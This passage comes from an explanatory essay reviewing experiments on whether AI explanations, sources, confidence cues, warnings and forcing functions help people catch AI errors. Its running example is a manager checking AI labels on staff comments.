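People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. The useful comparison is therefore between rows. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

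People could not tell good explanations from bad ones. Without sources, they rated how well Theta justified its answers at 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, they wanted to ask one 65% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 28% of the time if it also gave an explanation. If the same happens with comment 212, giving a neat reason with the label may keep the manager from opening a side thread.

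Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37% of the time when they opened a source, compared with 24% when they had sources but did not open them. The researchers did not control who clicked, so people who opened links may simply have been more careful. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and worse ones might not have helped.

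Which reply is best depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and overall accuracy was highest with sources alone, at about 53%, compared with 48% for explanations alone. If people kept agreeing at the rates in the table, a reply with both an explanation and sources would do better than sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone. Both scores are far below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer, because these people knew little about the questions. The manager is in a better position because they can read comment 212 and judge it for themselves.

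Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. A hurried manager could likewise accept an explanation that quotes "if you never see your children" as support for "satisfied with scheduling".

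### How sure the model is, and how sure it sounds

People either accept or reject a label, but they can trust it to varying degrees, and calibrated trust should be higher for labels that are more likely to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this by asking people to estimate, from a model's written explanation alone, the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence, which people normally do not see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and compared people's estimates with it.

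They used two measures. The first, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is one of the groups, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it and N is the total number of answers. Suppose the manager is 90% sure of each of 60 labels, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% sure of each of another 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

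A manager can have zero calibration error and still have no idea which labels to check. This happens if 90% of the labels are right and the manager is 90% sure of every one. The second measure, AUC, is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also too confident overall. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC did not differ meaningfully between long explanations (0.54) and replies that gave only the answer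 and how sure the model was (0.57).

People were least confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", more confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues varied these phrases regardless of the model's actual confidence. They later estimated what would happen if a model always worded its doubts accurately by keeping only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence, and found that both calibration and AUC improved.

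However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. The manager could make better use of such a warning, because checking a doubtful label on comment 212 only requires rereading one sentence.

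These results come from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. For the staff comments, software could estimate confidence by labelling each comment several times and showing how often the model chose each theme. That would flag comments the model labels inconsistently, but not mistakes it repeats because of the list of themes.

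### Warnings that lower trust

Chatbot makers usually address overreliance with a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better for people seeking health information. Of 500 participants, 116 saw only the standard line. The rest first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad reply. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, and some participants also read about how the models work.

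The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Cards about health reduced it more than general ones, and explaining how models worked had no clear additional effect. The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model, but confidence was slightly lower with the cards (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97), a difference that could be due to chance.

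One reason may be that many participants concluded in their comments that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The cards made people less inclined to choose a language model over a search engine for medical questions. They had no clear effect on its appeal as a companion, the only use for which people consistently preferred it.

Higher confidence may not have been an improvement. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most confident about when to use them. The cards brought this group closer to people who knew more, and some loss of confidence may have been justified. Zhou and colleagues relied on self-reports, so the study does not show whether participants later accepted fewer wrong answers or more right ones.

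A warning about comment 212 could be much more specific than "AI can make mistakes," which applies equally to all 400 labels. If the warning were "this list has no theme for complaints about scheduling," the manager would know which labels to reread.

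## Whether explanations help people find errors

An explanation can improve the manager's results just by making them accept more labels, without helping them find errors. To test whether explanations help people find errors, researchers need a measure that separates these two effects.

### Accepting more answers or judging them better

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from research on radar, separates how willing a person is to say yes from how well they can tell a signal from noise. For someone judging an AI's answers, saying yes means accepting the answer. The theory measures their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

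d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they accept 20% of them or 90%, because d′ is the difference between the z values for right and wrong answers. The average of the two z values measures how willing the person is to accept answers, and is positive if they lean towards accepting.

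Suppose again that 360 of the manager's 400 labels are right. The table shows invented results for a manager who gets no explanations, persuasive ones or informative ones.

| Explanations | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ | Errors found | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 288 (80%) | 20 (50%) | 0.8 | 20 | 308 |
| Persuasive | 324 (90%) | 27 (68%) | 0.8 | 13 | 337 |
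| Informative | 324 (90%) | 16 (40%) | 1.5 | 24 | 348 |

The persuasive explanations add 29 correct decisions, but the manager finds seven fewer errors. RAIR and RSR, the measures of reliance described earlier, would show this tradeoff. However, both also change when people simply become more willing to follow advice, whereas d′ stays about the same.

### Judging answers to exam problems

The experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* suits this measure well. High-school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Most of them could not solve the problems, so they had to rely on whatever came with the answer. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for every mistake. About 25 people saw each of five versions. The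 last two columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
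| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The table does not support the abstract's claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", or its claim that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. They also had the highest d′, which implies that, given one right and one wrong answer, they would pick the right one about 66% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the answers.

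The paper also states that only two-sided explanations and summaries of the trace led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did.

Two-sided explanations left people about as willing to accept answers as no explanation did, while traces and one-sided arguments made them more willing. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, readers may therefore be better off with two-sided explanations, even if these don't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (measured by d′) any better than a trace does.

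All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the gap between two-sided explanations (46.9%) and the answer alone (54.2%) is about one standard error. For both traces and two-sided explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage in d′ over the answer alone runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. A study would need about 300 judgments of right answers and 300 of wrong ones in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference in d′ of 0.4.

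The formal tests in the paper's appendix account for differences between people and between problems. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. People judged answers more accurately with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted more wrong answers with a one-sided argument than with both sides (p = 0.017). Accuracy with traces was almost identical to accuracy with two-sided explanations (p = 0.933). The appendix doesn't compare traces with the answer alone, although the abstract's claim about traces requires that comparison.

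Even the two significant results are fragile. They are two of 15 comparisons, and the appendix mentions no correction for multiple testing. The appendix also gives simpler intervals for the same two differences, and these include zero. The formal tests give narrower intervals than the raw counts would, which is odd because allowing for several judgments by the same person normally makes a comparison between groups less certain.

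Participants' ratings of the explanations were in a different order from their d′ scores. In 83% of cases, they said a one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72% for two-sided explanations and 57% for full traces. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). A confusing trace may have alerted them to an error. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

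### Both sides of the argument, or the original source

An older experiment compared two-sided explanations with the source text, which the manager always has. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group saw only the claim. The others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), its arguments for and against the claim, or both the passages and the explanation.

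ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often people reached the same verdict as ChatGPT. Only the groups given the ordinary explanation had seen ChatGPT's verdict, so agreement in the other groups did not come from following it.

| What people saw | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Agreed when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
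| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 44% | 0.76 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |

Si and colleagues report that two-sided explanations reduced overreliance compared with one-sided ones. Agreement with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts fell by 21 points, but agreement with its right verdicts also fell, by 14 points. People's ability to distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, measured by d′, was practically unchanged. Because ChatGPT was right much more often than wrong, people would have made more correct decisions with the one-sided explanation. At these rates, the two-sided explanation would do better only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time.

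Part of the difficulty was that ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim. For example, it wrote that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins when asked to support that claim, and fifth, the correct rank, when asked to refute it. A reader who did not already know the answer could not tell which was right. In about a quarter of cases, both arguments supported the same verdict, sometimes because ChatGPT had ignored the instruction to argue for the other side, and people found these cases easier.

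People who rejected a wrong one-sided explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. When they also had the passages, they mostly relied on those. People spent 2.5 minutes on each claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation alone. The passages may have helped people judge a little better, but with only 16 people in each group, the differences in d′ between the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance.

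### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Small experiments like these can disagree by chance. A meta-analysis reduces that problem by combining many of them. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference in standard deviations, which puts accuracy scores and error rates on a common scale.

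People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The AI's explanations made no significant difference to performance, and the researchers suggest that the field should give them less attention.

Who was better at the task mattered far more. People and AI together beat either one alone when the people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. When the same researchers had people identify birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. If so, the manager should do fairly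 well at catching wrong labels on short comments in plain English, and worse at judging a statistical claim about all 400.

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

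This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). They may not have helped people find errors, since people could also have gained by accepting more answers from an AI that was better than they were. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

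They also found that crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. Most of the experiments on explanations and errors described here recruited people online. Professionals who know their subject and face the consequences of their decisions might therefore benefit more, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

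### When checking is easier than doing the work

Some explanations can work well even if explanations don't help much on average. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check the AI's answer. They think it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to how the AI reached that answer. Even with a perfectly accurate list of the words that influenced a label, the manager would still have to work out whether the label was right.

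Their best example is a maze. If an AI says there is a route from the entrance to the exit, a person who wants to check this without help has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are like this: finding a solution can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed one is quick.

Checking the line can show that a route exists, but not that there is none. If the line crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may work. The manager has a similar problem with the summary of staff comments. Quoting comment 212 is enough to prove that at least one employee finds the rota hard on family life. But if the summary claims that nobody does, no quotation can prove it, although a single complaint would disprove it.

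Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to check the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better than either alone in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew how each study had turned out when they judged which explanations allowed checking.

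*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tests the closely related idea that people accept wrong answers because checking takes more effort than it seems worth. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. If the explanation made checking much easier, people should check more and accept fewer errors.

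In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On hard mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given explanations, especially ones that were easier to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced how often they accepted wrong ones, with the same AI and mazes. In the last study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to follow and on explanations for difficult mazes.

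This makes accepting an error look more like a decision about where to put effort than like gullibility. Suppose the manager takes ten seconds to reread a comment and check its label. If one label in ten is wrong, finding each error takes about 100 seconds. If the software could point to a group of labels of which one in three is wrong, finding each error would take about 30 seconds, and the manager would have a much better reason to look.

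More recent evidence suggests that the same kind of explanation can make answers easy to check on one task but not on another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers chose questions so that 60% of them were answered correctly. The table shows the results for the four groups of 20.

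| What came with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people use its right answers and recover from its wrong ones. The group that read them was the only one to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. d′ can't be calculated from these figures, because someone who rejected a wrong answer might then have chosen another wrong one. The gain in recovery is about 2.7 standard errors by a simple calculation that ignores that each person made four judgments. The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and for overall accuracy, so one of the two was probably copied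 by mistake.

The result is relevant to the argument about checking because the expert explanations came from an earlier study that Fok and Weld had listed among those whose explanations did not allow checking. People rated ChatGPT-5's explanations as clearer. A logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, so a clear enough argument may let readers find the faulty step themselves.

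The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. A written explanation may be hard to match to a picture. With explanations from another language model, people recovered from only 16% of its errors. In a separate test, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

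### Designs that make people check

If people skip checking because it takes effort, software can make skipping harder. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested and explained an answer, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some designs showed the suggestion at once, while others required people to give their own answer, click a button or wait 30 seconds before seeing it. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

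When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. The three forcing functions did not clearly differ, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short delay.

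People answered 57% of all the questions correctly with forcing functions and 56% without. Those figures imply that forcing functions lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. People rejected more bad advice but also some good advice, and because good advice was three times as common, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. By the same rough calculation, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people did get better at telling good advice from bad. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

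People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them. Those who trusted the AI more, or wanted to use the system more often, did worse when its suggestion was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could easily choose the one with which users miss the most errors.

A less intrusive approach is to turn the explanation into a question. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), tested this with about 200 people who judged whether statements were logically sound. People who got questions from the AI spotted flawed statements more accurately than people who got ordinary explanations or no help. For comment 212, the software might show the question, "Would someone who never sees their children because of the rota be satisfied with it?" Answering takes a few seconds and directs the manager back to the part of the comment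 that the label leaves out. But the question has to be useful. If the model had missed the clause about children, its question could be whether "fine" expresses approval, and the manager would look in the wrong place.

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, recommends placing questions beside AI outputs. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises companies to test them with the system's intended users.

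Another approach is to design explanations around the mistake a user is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* compared ordinary explanations with ones that set the AI's reasoning beside the answer a person would probably give. The contrastive explanations improved people's own skill at the task without making their decisions with the AI less accurate. With this approach, the AI might tell the manager that a quick reader would probably stop at "fine", then explain how the rest of the sentence changes its meaning. This could help the manager interpret later comments too, including those the model gets wrong.

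Direct comparisons between designs are rare. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it, some with the model's less certain words highlighted in red, and some with the final answer removed so that they had to work it out from the reasoning. The table covers the LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

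| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the final answer removed | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting reduced switching to wrong advice by 18 points and switching to right advice by 14, so most of its effect was to make people warier of advice in general. The reminder did best and was the only design that significantly improved the ratio of good switches to bad ones (p = 0.04).

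A reminder may not be enough. The result did not repeat on the jars, where none of the designs made people better at choosing when to rely on the advice. Each participant also saw the reminder only a few times, while the manager would see it beside all 400 labels. Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore warnings that appear constantly.

In the jar task, removing the final answer made people less likely to follow both bad and good advice. Counting any move towards the advice as following it, they followed bad advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, and good advice 67% of the time instead of 91%. Their ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d′, barely changed, at about 0.3. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first estimate. All three designs made people rate the advice as less helpful. On the LSAT questions,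 people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, so it would not have helped them choose which answers to check again.

Checking also takes longer the more outputs it covers. A 30-second delay before each of 400 labels would add three hours and 20 minutes to the manager's afternoon. It would take perhaps 20 minutes to hide only the 40 labels that changed most often over repeated runs and have the manager label those comments before seeing the AI's labels.
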